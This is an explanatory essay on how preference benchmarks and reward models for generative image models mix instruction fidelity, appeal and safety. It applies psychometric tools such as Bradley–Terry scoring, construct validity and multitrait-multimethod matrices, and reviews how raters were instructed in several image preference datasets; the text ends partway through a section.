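# Separating instruction fidelity from appeal when measuring whether generative models are aligned

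## What is being measured, and how to test whether two scores differ

Generative models produce text, images or other media in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Developers often describe one model as better aligned than another because people prefer its outputs, or because software that imitates people's choices ranks them higher. But someone comparing two outputs may pick one because it did what the prompt asked, because it is more pleasant to look at or read, or because the alternative is offensive or dangerous. Preference scores may therefore mix these qualities. Psychologists have developed ways to test for such mixing, having spent more than a century trying to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety.

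Two models receive the prompt "a black dog beside a red bicycle, with a yellow umbrella against the wall". One returns an attractive dusk scene with soft light, but leaves out the umbrella. The other returns a flat, badly lit picture with all three items in place. An illustrator working to a script needs the umbrella, while someone looking for a desktop background probably doesn't care about it, yet if both vote, their votes go into the same tally.

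### Three qualities, and three senses of "aligned"

Instruction fidelity is how fully an output does what the prompt asked. Papers on image generation also call it prompt adherence, faithfulness or text-image alignment. Appeal is how pleasing an output is, regardless of whether it follows the prompt. In an image this means beauty, and in text it means style and tone. Safety is whether an output avoids harm, including harm that the user asked for, so it can conflict with fidelity. If a user asks for a poison recipe, a model that supplies a working one has followed the prompt completely, while a model that refuses has not followed it at all. The dusk scene has high appeal and imperfect fidelity, the flat picture has the reverse, and both are safe.

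Researchers use the word "aligned" loosely. It can mean that an image is faithful to its text, which is how *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) uses "text–image alignment". It can also mean that outputs match what people like. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) reviews methods for "aligning" image models that learn from pairs of images and a record of which one people chose. Writers on AI safety mostly use the word more broadly, to mean that a system acts as its makers or users intend, in untested situations as well as tested ones.

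A model can become more aligned in one of these senses and less aligned in another. *Position* (2025) compared image models before and after training toward general aesthetic goals, using prompts that asked for unconventional looks, and found that the training conflicted with following the instructions. If alignment means matching preferences, the models were more aligned after that training.

### From votes to a score

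Most preference benchmarks, tests that score models by which outputs people or a stand-in for them prefer, start from pairwise choices. On an arena, a public site for such comparisons, a visitor sees two anonymous models' outputs for one prompt and votes for one of them. Thousands of votes have to become a single ranking, and the usual tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each competitor a number and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

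P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If a and b are equal, each side wins half the time. If a exceeds b by 1, A wins about 73% of comparisons. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any prediction, so a generative model's score has meaning only relative to the others in the pool.

Elo points, which come from chess, express the same relation in different units. The formula becomes 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400)), so one Bradley–Terry unit is about 174 points. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The chess procedure adjusts ratings after every game, so the order of games slightly affects the ratings, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit can use all the votes at once.

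Neither version records why anyone voted. Suppose that a voter's liking for an output is a weighted sum of its fidelity, appeal and safety. Model P has fidelity 0.9 and appeal 0.5, model Q has fidelity 0.5 and appeal 0.9, and the two are equally safe. Voters who give fidelity a weight of 3 and appeal a weight of 1 value P at 3.2 and Q at 2.4, a difference of 0.8, so P wins 69% of the time. If the weights are swapped, Q wins 69% of the time, though neither model has changed. A rise in one model's score over time is also ambiguous. With the original weights, a gain of 0.8 could come from adding 0.27 of fidelity or 0.8 of appeal. The weights depend on who votes, what prompts they bring, and perhaps how long they look, since it takes longer to notice that an umbrella is missing than to see that an image is beautiful.

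Voters also differ in what they prefer. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes mixture versions of the model that give each group of voters its own set of scores. The plain version averages over the groups. If half the voters care only about fidelity and choose P 88% of the time, and the other half care only about appeal and choose Q 88% of the time, P and Q receive equal scores, as two indistinguishable models would.

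Preferences can even run in a circle. Say equal groups of voters care only about fidelity, only about appeal and only about safety, and three models rank A, B, C on fidelity, B, C, A on appeal and C, A, B on safety. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. No set of scores with one number per model can reproduce this cycle. Fang and colleagues note that n competitors have n(n−1)/2 separate win probabilities, which the Bradley–Terry model describes with n−1 free parameters. For ten models, that is 45 probabilities and nine parameters.

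Developers train reward models with the same formula. The competitors are outputs, and a neural network computes each score from the prompt and the output. Training adjusts the network until the outputs people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. The network can then score outputs that no person has seen, and developers use those scores to rank models or as the target when they train a generator. The scores reflect whatever weight the original voters gave to fidelity, appeal and safety, as well as the network's own errors.

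A model judge is a general language or vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) prompted to grade or compare outputs. It needs no training on votes, and its user can ask about fidelity and appeal in separate questions. A judge can also rank outputs consistently while scoring them much too high or too low. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 such judges score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, which would make them look nearly interchangeable, yet the most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart on average. One upgrade within a single model family lowered scores by 133 points. Correlation does not detect such shifts because it measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

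### What a test measures

In psychology, a construct is the quality a test is supposed to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the test's score reflects it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains that construct validity matters when no available criterion fully defines the quality and the tester has to rely on indirect signs. By contrast, an employer who uses a block-moving test to predict job performance only needs to know whether it predicts performance, and a spelling test can be justified by showing that it samples fairly from the words that matter.

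Their example is a hypothetical test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support a claim that X predicts sweating, but a claim that X measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other explanations. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students take failure badly. More evidence can separate the two explanations. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations are as informative as the high ones, because a measure of ambition should have correlated with class or vocational aims.

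The same is true of a preference score. If a company wants to know which of two images its customers will choose, votes from similar customers predict that, and the company needs little other evidence. If the company says that its new model follows instructions better, or is better aligned in the sense safety researchers use, it is making a claim about a construct, which the vote total alone can't support.

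Human ratings of fidelity aren't automatically the right standard either. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch, and came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved more regular, physics explained why it worked, and nobody now uses touch to correct it. People could likewise come to trust a checklist score over human ratings. This score uses yes/no questions to measure the share of a prompt's separate demands that an output meets. When a checklist score and a human rating differ about the umbrella, the checklist may well be right. But the difference alone doesn't show that it is, because a surprisingly low correlation may come from a fault in either test or in the assumption that both measure the same thing.

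### The halo effect and the matrix that exposes it

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality colours their ratings of others. His evidence included a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices, which seemed far too high to be true. Similarly, a voter who finds the dusk scene lovely may give it a generous mark for following the prompt.

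"Far too high to be true" is a weak argument, though. Perhaps clever teachers do speak better. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, replaced the appeal to common sense with a design. They treated every test as a union of a construct and a method, since the score responds to both. To pull the two apart, a researcher measures at least two constructs by at least two methods each and tabulates all the correlations. That table is the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They then looked for four things in it:

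1. Measures of one construct by different methods correlate clearly above zero. This is convergent validity.
2. Those correlations exceed the ones between different constructs measured by different methods.
3. They also exceed the ones between different constructs measured by the same method.
4. The constructs relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods supply the scores.

Every item after convergent validity on this list is evidence of discriminant validity, which means that measures of different constructs should agree less than measures of the same construct. Many validation reports cover only convergent validity, but a test can show convergence and still measure the wrong thing.

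In this example with invented numbers, human raters and a model judge each score the same generated images for fidelity and for appeal. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely each measurement agrees with itself when repeated.

| Invented data | Fidelity, human | Appeal, human | Fidelity, judge | Appeal, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, human | (0.80) | | | |
| Appeal, human | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
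| Fidelity, judge | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| Appeal, judge | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 | (0.90) |

Human fidelity ratings correlate with the judge's fidelity scores at 0.45, and the two appeal measures also correlate at 0.45. Reported alone, as a check that the judge "agrees moderately with humans", that would pass. It also beats the 0.35 between measures that share neither construct nor method, if not by much. The matrix fails on the comparison with 0.70. A person who wanted to guess an image's human fidelity rating would do better with the human appeal rating than with the judge's fidelity score. Sharing a method matters more here than sharing a construct, and so neither instrument has shown that its two questions measure two things. (With only two constructs there is no pattern of relations to compare, so the last item on the list doesn't apply.)

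The difference between 0.70 and 0.35 estimates the method effect, which is the part of the agreement that comes from the method. Halo can produce it, and so can a shared scale, because some raters mark everything high. The remaining 0.35 might be a real relation between fidelity and appeal, or some source of error common to people and judges.

The consequence is worse for measuring the contrast between the two images of the dog. Subtracting appeal from fidelity for each image gives the plain, complete picture a high number and the beautiful, incomplete one a low number. If all four scores have equal spread, the human and judge versions of this difference correlate at only 0.33. The two methods agree fairly well on which images are good overall, but much less on whether an image is stronger in fidelity or in appeal.

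If the 0.45 and the 0.70 were swapped, the matrix would support two distinct constructs. Real data from psychology have often looked more like the failing case. One matrix that Campbell and Fiske collected, from 1934, covers schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 within the classmates' ratings, while the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 between the two methods. Evidently, the classmates' overall opinion of each child influenced their ratings of every trait.

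Researchers still use the design. Marsh and colleagues have extended it with latent correlations, which estimate how the underlying constructs relate after a statistical model accounts for measurement error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a matrix from language models' answers to personality questionnaires. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*.

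Model judges may agree with one another only because they share a habit. The matrix guards against mistaking this for independent confirmation by checking the judges against another method. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), three vision-language judges and a group of people compared pairs of images for how strongly each showed evidence of certain values. The judges agreed with one another on 74% of pairs, and the people agreed with one another on 54%. Yet the best judge reached only 0.30 with the human majority on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the other two reached 0.12 and 0.14. Most of the disagreement between the judges and the people was over ties. The human majority called 30 of the 60 pairs about the same, while the judges' majority did so for only 5.

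Model judges do better on other questions. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports correlations between human and model-judge ratings ranging from 0.57 for content coherence to 0.70 for relevance to the prompt, about as high as those between human raters. This is good convergent evidence for fidelity. Discriminant evidence would also require the correlations between different qualities, especially between the same judge's relevance and beauty scores.

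Measuring halo in a judge is harder than computing that cell, because essays or images that are good in one respect are often good in others. Sunkavalli found that judges' marks for five aspects of an essay correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because of real differences in writing ability. After a statistical model controlled for ability, an average correlation of 0.26 remained. Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the remaining correlation in the six cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. It is still unclear whether judges have more halo than trained human raters. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but a later check in which both marked the same essays suggested the opposite.

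### Correcting for noise

A low correlation between two measures is tempting evidence that they measure different things. It may only mean that one of them is noisy. Charles Spearman dealt with this in 1904, in a paper which, as Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, recounts, split an observed score into a true score and an error and introduced parallel tests as a way of measuring reliability. Reliability in this sense is the share of the variation in observed scores that is not error. Random errors in two tests don't move together, so they add nothing to what the tests have in common, but they do widen the spread of each, and the correlation shrinks. Spearman's correction reverses the shrinkage:

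true r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose that fidelity and appeal ratings correlate at 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81. Even if both ratings measured the same construct, measurement error would limit their expected correlation to the square root of 0.64 × 0.81, which is 0.72. Dividing 0.60 by 0.72 gives a corrected correlation of 0.83, so the underlying relation is strong even though the observed one looks moderate. With reliabilities of 0.36 and 0.49, the same correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.71.

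The corrected correlation is an estimate and can be wrong. Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that it sometimes exceeds 1, a sign that the errors were not random, and that it is unsuitable for tests of statistical significance. The correction also does not improve the measurements themselves. When one rater answers both questions in the same minute, a passing mood affects both answers, so their errors are correlated, and the correction increases a correlation that was already inflated.

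The correction also does not remove method effects. A steady bias recurs in every measurement, so it counts as part of the true score. In the schoolchildren's data, the correction raises the agreement between methods on courtesy from 0.13 to 0.27, because noise in the very unreliable word-association test (reliability 0.28) had hidden part of that agreement. But it also raises the correlation between courtesy and honesty within the classmates' ratings from 0.74 to 0.91, so those ratings still fail to separate the two traits.

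The difference between two scores is noisier than either score. If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.70, as the human ratings do in the invented matrix, their difference has a reliability of only about 0.33, because subtraction removes most of what the ratings share but leaves the errors of both. A benchmark can therefore rank images dependably on fidelity and on appeal and still be poor at finding the images where the two differ. Adding more raters per image helps, but running one judge more times helps less than it seems to. Sunkavalli found that one or two scorings were enough for a judge to agree with itself at 0.80 or better, and that further repetition made the score steadier but not more accurate.

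### When a high correlation is real

A high correlation is also ambiguous, because either a halo effect or a real connection between the qualities can produce it. Part of that connection comes from preference itself, because people care about getting what they asked for. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* gives examples in which both images are high quality and people preferred the more faithful one, such as a picture with the two portals the prompt requested over a picture with one. For images like these, a preference vote is a fair measure of fidelity.

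The larger source of correlation is probably that better models tend to improve at everything. A newer model is usually trained on more data with more computation, so it draws both better hands and the right number of umbrellas. Suppose this general quality accounts for 80% of the variation among models in fidelity and 80% in appeal, and the remaining variation in each is unrelated. The two scores will then correlate at 0.80 across models, even if raters never confuse fidelity with appeal. Within the outputs of a single model, the correlation might be close to zero. A strong correlation between two leaderboards is therefore compatible with either two good, separate measures or two copies of one measure.

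One remedy is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two scores are related when the common factor is held constant. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) did this for vision-language models that rated the technical quality of photographs. Among photographs that people had rated as equally good, the models' ratings still rose with an automatic estimate of how attractive the picture was, with partial correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in four of five models on one standard photo collection. To the extent that the human ratings capture real quality, it can't explain this remaining correlation, so the models' quality ratings partly reflected appeal.

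The other remedy is to edit the picture and see which score changes. Painting the umbrella out of a complete picture, with the light unchanged, should lower a fidelity score and hardly move an appeal score. Improving the light, with the objects unchanged, should do the reverse. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to text, using scientific claims that might overstate their evidence. Some edits changed only wording or format, which should not affect the verdict. Others changed what the claim asserted, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. Across seven model judges, with thresholds set so that the judges were comparably steady, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Harmless edits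 alone can't show that a judge is sound, because a judge that gave every input the same verdict would score 100% on them.

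## What raters of generated images are asked

How much a missing umbrella lowers an image's score depends partly on what researchers ask the raters. Most automatic preference scores for images derive from a few datasets published since 2023, and the instructions given to raters differ a great deal between them. For one dataset, raters had to rank the better-looking image first even when the other followed the prompt more closely. For another, raters picked whichever image they liked, without being given any criteria. Papers still report the resulting scores side by side under the single heading "human preference", as *Seeing Through Preferences* does with three of them.

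### Choices without criteria

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, built the first Human Preference Dataset (HPD) without asking raters a question. They took 25,205 choices from the logs of a chat channel where people generated images with Stable Diffusion, an openly available model. A user typed a prompt, usually got four images, and sent one back to the bot for refinement. The researchers counted that image as the preferred one and trained a reward model, HPS, on the choices. The user may have picked the image because it was beautiful or accurate, or just because it seemed the easiest to repair.

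For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app to collect users' choices between images. The user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks the preferred one or declares a tie. The app keeps replacing the rejected image with a new one until the user changes the prompt. The researchers trained their reward model, PickScore, on 583,747 of these comparisons from 4,375 users. A second version of the dataset has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026), which still uses it.

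In Pick-a-Pic, the person who judges the images also wrote the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues argue that this matters because a prompt often leaves out details its author had in mind, and a paid rater can't fill them in. To see how much outsiders miss, they asked friends and colleagues to guess the users' choices. The guesses scored 68.0%. Random guessing scored 56.8% (a tie earns half a point), and so did software that rated only the images' looks. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, scored 60.8%, and PickScore scored 70.5%. Neither looks nor text match alone explains the choices, at least as measured by those two rather crude scorers.

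Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, sometimes ones that followed the prompt less closely. This is weak evidence that users care more about looks than about fidelity to the prompt. CLIP was trained only to match images with texts, so any scorer that gives some weight to looks will favor more attractive images than CLIP does.

Many users ask for beauty in their prompts. Pick-a-Pic's prompts include phrases such as "insanely detailed portrait" and "award winning". A plain image doesn't do part of what these users asked, so instruction fidelity and appeal are hard to separate for such prompts.

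The dataset also records which user made each choice, so researchers can look for differences in taste that a pooled score averages out. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personalised rewards to the choices of the 631 users who made the most comparisons, then tests those rewards on 50 held-out pairs per user.

### Instructions that set priorities

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired raters through an annotation company and gave them detailed criteria. Raters scored each image from 1 to 7 on how well it matched the text, on its "fidelity", and overall. They ticked boxes for problems such as deformed bodies, violence or sexual content. Then they ranked the four to nine images that shared a prompt. The dataset, ImageRewardDB, covers 8,878 prompts and 136,892 pairs of images.

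"Fidelity" here means image quality, not how closely the image follows the prompt. An image of Spider-Man loses marks if he has three legs. But the top mark is for "No image errors, beautiful and coordinated pictures", so the question covers both correct anatomy and beauty, and a rater cannot report that an image is correct but ugly.

When the criteria conflict, raters should usually put image quality and harmlessness above text match, according to their instructions, so a less toxic image should rank above a more faithful one. The exception is an image that matches the text clearly better, is only slightly worse in the other respects, and contains nothing sensitive.

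The reward model, also called ImageReward, learned only from the rankings, not from the separate scores for text match and quality. However, the annotation software rejected any ranking that contradicted a rater's earlier scores. Xu and colleagues also suspected a halo effect in those scores, in which the quality of a poor enough image may affect people's judgement of whether its objects match the text.

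Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, gave looks a higher priority still. For HPD v2, raters ranked images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". A more attractive and better-made image ranks first even when the other matches the prompt better. Text match decides the ranking only when the images are about equally appealing. In one worked example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", an image with elf-like ears in place of horns should rank above one that is blurred and malformed.

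This rule was reasonable for broken images. Body problems were common in 2023, when Xu and colleagues found them in about 21% of images, averaged over types of prompt, and few people want a picture of a mangled animal even if it follows the prompt. But the rule also applies when both images are sound and one is simply nicer to look at.

HPD v2 contains 798,090 pairwise choices on 433,760 images. Most of these choices come from rankings of four images, and each ranking produces six pairwise choices. The 645,090 choices in the training set represent 107,515 rankings, each by one rater.

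Before generating the images, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT shorten users' prompts by removing words about style, lighting, image quality and artists. Such words often contradict one another and can confuse raters. An eight-phrase prompt for the goddess Isis, which included "renaissance oil painting" and "hyper-realist", became a one-sentence request for a regal depiction of her. Images had fewer requirements to meet under the shortened prompts, so raters probably had to decide on looks more often.

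The third version, HPD v3, came with a reward model that *HPSv3* (2025) describes. Raters chose between two images on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence. The description of the procedure doesn't rank these criteria. Before starting, raters had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs with an agreement level above 95%. These pairs and choices by users of the image service Midjourney made up 1.17 million training comparisons. Raters are likely to disagree when one image looks better and the other follows the prompt more closely, so the filter probably removed many of the pairs that would show how people weigh appeal against fidelity to the prompt.

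For the 2024 Multi-dimensional Human Preference dataset (MHP), raters made separate choices for aesthetics, detail, text match and overall preference. The dataset contains 918,315 choices on 607,541 images, and its reward model, MPS, can score each quality separately.

| Dataset | Size | What the rater decides | What the rater has to settle alone | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | 25,205 choices | Which image to send back for refinement | Everything | HPS |
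| Pick-a-Pic | 583,747 training comparisons; 851,293 pairs in version 2 | Which of two images to prefer, or a tie | All criteria and their weights | PickScore |
| ImageRewardDB | 136,892 pairs | Scores for text match, quality and overall; a ranking that usually puts quality and harmlessness first | When a better text match is clear enough to win | ImageReward |
| HPD v2 | 798,090 choices | A ranking by appeal, with text match as tie-breaker | What is attractive, and when two images are close enough for the prompt to decide | HPS v2 |
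| HPD v3 | 1.17 million training comparisons | Which of two images is better on aesthetics, text match and coherence | How to weigh the three | HPSv3 |
| MHP | 918,315 choices | Which image is better on aesthetics, on detail, on text match, and overall | How to weigh the qualities in the overall choice | MPS |

Under HPD v2's rules, the dusk scene with the missing umbrella beats the flat, complete picture because it is more attractive. Under ImageRewardDB's rules, the flat picture probably wins because it clearly matches the text better and is dull rather than defective. On Pick-a-Pic, the result depends on why the user wanted the picture. In MHP, the dusk scene should win on aesthetics and the flat picture on text match.

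Reward models also do best on the dataset they were trained on. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, PickScore gets 70.5%, HPS 66.7% and ImageReward 61.1%. On ImageReward's own test set, Xu and colleagues report 65.1% for ImageReward, 62.8% for PickScore and 60.8% for HPS. The instructions to raters may be one reason, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, images and raters, and the reward models differ in design. Isolating the effect of the question requires varying its wording while keeping the images the same, ideally with wordings assigned to raters at random.

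### Four ways to ask about fidelity

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, kept the images the same. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, generated images from about 2,000 prompts with four models: Imagen, Muse, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Forty raters gave about 108,000 answers over 2,675 hours, using four question formats, or templates:

- On a Likert scale, raters answered "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" with a number from 1 to 5.
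- In the word-level template, they marked each word of the prompt as aligned or not aligned with the image.
- In the yes/no template, they answered questions that software had generated from the prompt.
- In the side-by-side template, they saw two models' images and chose the more consistent one.

Raters could also answer "unsure" in every template. All four templates ask only about instruction fidelity, so appeal should not affect the answers. If all four measure fidelity well, they should rank the models in the same order.

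Whether they did depended on the prompts. One half of the prompts, written to test particular skills such as counting, colour and lettering, produced consistent results at the extremes: Muse had the highest average and Stable Diffusion 1.5 the lowest on all three templates that score images singly. The other half, which the researchers resampled from existing collections, did not. These are the average scores on the resampled prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

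| Model | Likert | Word-level | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Imagen came last under the Likert and word-level templates, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last under yes/no questions. The differences between the two models were statistically significant, with Imagen doing worse under the Likert and word-level templates but better under the yes/no and side-by-side ones. A company could therefore truthfully report that either model followed instructions better, depending on which template it gave its raters.

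"Unsure" answers may account for some of the reversal. In the word-level template, raters gave them 43.5% of the time for Imagen and 13.4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same prompts. The software that writes the yes/no questions can also introduce errors. For one prompt that asked for no cars, it generated a question about whether there were cars. Likert and word-level raters gave the images from Imagen, Muse and SDXL full marks, but the same images scored 0.5 on the yes/no questions.

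Raters also agreed more under some templates than others. Wiles and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Averaged over the models, word-level marking scored 0.76 on the resampled prompts and 0.69 on the skill prompts. Yes/no questions scored 0.66 and 0.73, and the Likert scale scored 0.64 and 0.58. Side-by-side choice scored lowest on both, at 0.45 and 0.55.

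This matters for arenas, which rely on side-by-side choice, though the comparison is a little unfair to that method. Someone who marks every word makes many easy decisions, while someone choosing between two images makes only one, often between images with different faults. Agreement also depends on how far apart the models are. In HPD v2's test set, raters agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, and 65% of the time when comparing it with its predecessor. Arena voters who compare two leading models are presumably closer to the second case.

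Dropping prompts that divide raters can improve agreement. Some prompts need specialist knowledge ("A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf") and others are subjective ("a futuristic sculpture"). Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which disagreement was below half its maximum for every model and every template that scores images one at a time. This left 531 resampled prompts and 725 skill prompts, out of about 1,000 each. Average agreement on side-by-side choices, which were not used to select the prompts, rose from 0.45 to 0.47 on the resampled prompts and from 0.55 to 0.62 on the skill prompts.

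After ambiguous prompts were filtered out, all four templates agreed on every pair of models for the skill prompts, but they still conflicted for the resampled prompts, where the reversal between Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 persisted. So ambiguous prompts weren't the only cause. The remaining prompts may also be easier, and filtering removes requests that people do make of image models, such as futuristic sculptures.

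Even on the filtered prompts, the templates often gave different results for individual images. Likert, word-level and yes/no scores each predicted the side-by-side result for only about 71% of image pairs. A 70% agreement rate between preference votes and checklist scores would therefore not by itself show that voters care about something other than fidelity, because two ways of asking people about fidelity agree about as often.

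Correlations between the templates measure convergent validity and set a similar limit, since any correlation between fidelity and appeal has to be lower. Within each model's images, Likert scores correlated with word-level and yes/no scores at 0.51 to 0.67, and the word-level and yes/no scores correlated with each other at 0.56 to 0.81.

### One judgement or several

Researchers haven't settled on a single way to ask raters about generated images. In *Seeing Through Preferences* (November 2026), three people ranked images from three models. Their instructions list three factors (prompt alignment, aesthetic quality, and composition and coherence), followed by "Use all factors jointly". The factors overlap because "scene structure" comes under prompt alignment and "spatial relationships" under composition, so a dog on the wrong side of the bicycle could count against an image twice. The raters'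 rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71, where 1 means identical order. This shows that the raters combined the factors in similar ways, but not how much weight they gave each one.

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image models can use factual knowledge, with prompts such as "a convex lens converges parallel light rays", and scores instruction following separately from image quality and aesthetics. Three people rate each image from 1 to 5 on image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction, while a model judge scores instruction following with a weighted checklist. A factual error doesn't lower the quality mark unless the image also has a visible defect, such as blur or distortion. Aesthetics covers composition, colour and lighting, but omitting a colour that the prompt specified counts against instruction following instead. Before any discussion, the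 raters' marks had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. The three marks were within one point of each other in 87% of cases.

Yu and colleagues keep the overall question because, they argue, satisfaction is not a weighted sum of the other qualities. One serious error can make a beautiful scientific diagram useless, while in a looser task beauty may make up for a small mistake, and a fixed formula would miss both effects. The argument is plausible, but their four worked examples don't demonstrate it. In all four, the overall mark equals the average of the marks for the five separate qualities, rounded to a whole number. For example, a Midjourney image with marks of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 received 2 overall.

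A broader argument for asking one question about the whole image is that people use images whole. An illustrator, for example, either accepts a picture or asks for another. Adding up separate scores requires weights, and whoever picks them may pick badly, whereas someone who judges the whole image applies their own weights. The prompt's author may also care about things that no list of criteria includes.

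This reasoning supports Pick-a-Pic's question far better than HPD v2's. In Pick-a-Pic, the people who wanted the images set the weights given to fidelity and appeal. HPD v2's contractors judged images made from other people's prompts under a rule that put appeal first, so the researchers who wrote the rule partly set the weights. A high HPS v2 score is therefore a poor guide to instruction fidelity and an imperfect record of what users want.

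Studies can ask raters for both an overall judgement and separate ones, and the extra questions need not take much longer. In the Gecko study, word-level marking took about 30 seconds longer per image than a Likert score. But the answers can still influence each other. KnowVis's raters could see the model judge's evidence while giving their own marks, so if their overall satisfaction correlates with the judge's scores, some of that agreement may come from seeing the evidence.

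## Six qualities rated on the same pairs of images

When the same people judge the same images both overall and on separate qualities, researchers can see which qualities correlate with overall preference. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson collected such judgements for *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), using pairs of images from 14 openly available models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the much stronger Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt in PartiPrompts, a public collection.

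The raters were more than 40 AI researchers. Each of them rated about 30 pairs, so the dataset has roughly 1,200 pairs, with one rater per pair. Raters used a five-point scale that ran from the first image being significantly better to the second being significantly better. They gave seven ratings for each pair, one overall and one for each of six qualities, and could answer "not relevant" when a quality didn't apply. These are the definitions they saw:

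- Aesthetics: "aesthetically better"
- Composition: "physical compositional (location/count) details of the prompt"
- Style: "stylistic/color details"
- Artifacts: "diffusiony sparkles or random unrendered parts of images", not counting deformed objects
- Anatomy: "better anatomy/object shape (e.g. no deformation or missing parts)"
- Object adherence: "relevant objects from the prompt"

Object adherence and composition are parts of instruction fidelity. If the prompt asks for a dog beside a bicycle and a yellow umbrella, leaving out the umbrella is an object adherence error, and drawing two dogs is a composition error. Style is also part of fidelity when the prompt names a style or colour. Aesthetics, artifacts and anatomy mostly concern how good the image looks.

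### Objects and overall preference

The raters' overall preference correlated strongly with every quality except object adherence, and it was closely tied to aesthetics. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that requested objects may be relatively unimportant to people. If so, a model could rank higher on preference while leaving out objects the prompt asked for.

Even then, it wouldn't follow that people ignore the prompt, because composition correlated strongly with overall preference. Composition also correlated with object adherence. An extended version of the paper calls this association strong, but Parthasarathy and colleagues dropped that word in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026. Composition can correlate with both object adherence and overall preference even if those two hardly correlate with each other. For example, if composition correlates at 0.7 with each of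 them, the correlation between the two can be anywhere from about 0 to 1.

An automatic score also suggests that the prompt mattered to the raters. VQAScore is computed by asking a vision-language model whether an image shows what the prompt describes, without asking about beauty. Its correlation with the raters' overall preferences was 0.36, close to the 0.40 for HPS v2, which was trained on data that prioritised appeal. VQAScore probably favours clear, well-made images somewhat, because their contents are easier to recognise, so the 0.36 may not come from fidelity alone.

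### When both images contain the objects

A correlation between two ratings depends on how much each varies in the sample. For example, height predicts basketball performance less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall, than it would among the general public. This effect, called restriction of range, could have lowered the correlation for object adherence, because when both images contain every object the prompt asked for, the rater can't use objects to choose between them.

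Suppose that one image lacks a requested object in 5% of pairs. In those pairs, raters always mark the complete image as significantly better, both on objects and overall. In the other 95%, the images tie on objects, and overall ratings spread evenly over the five points of the scale for other reasons. A missing object always decides the overall preference, yet object ratings and overall ratings correlate at only 0.31. If an object were missing in half of the pairs, the correlation would be 0.82, even though the raters' priorities were the same.

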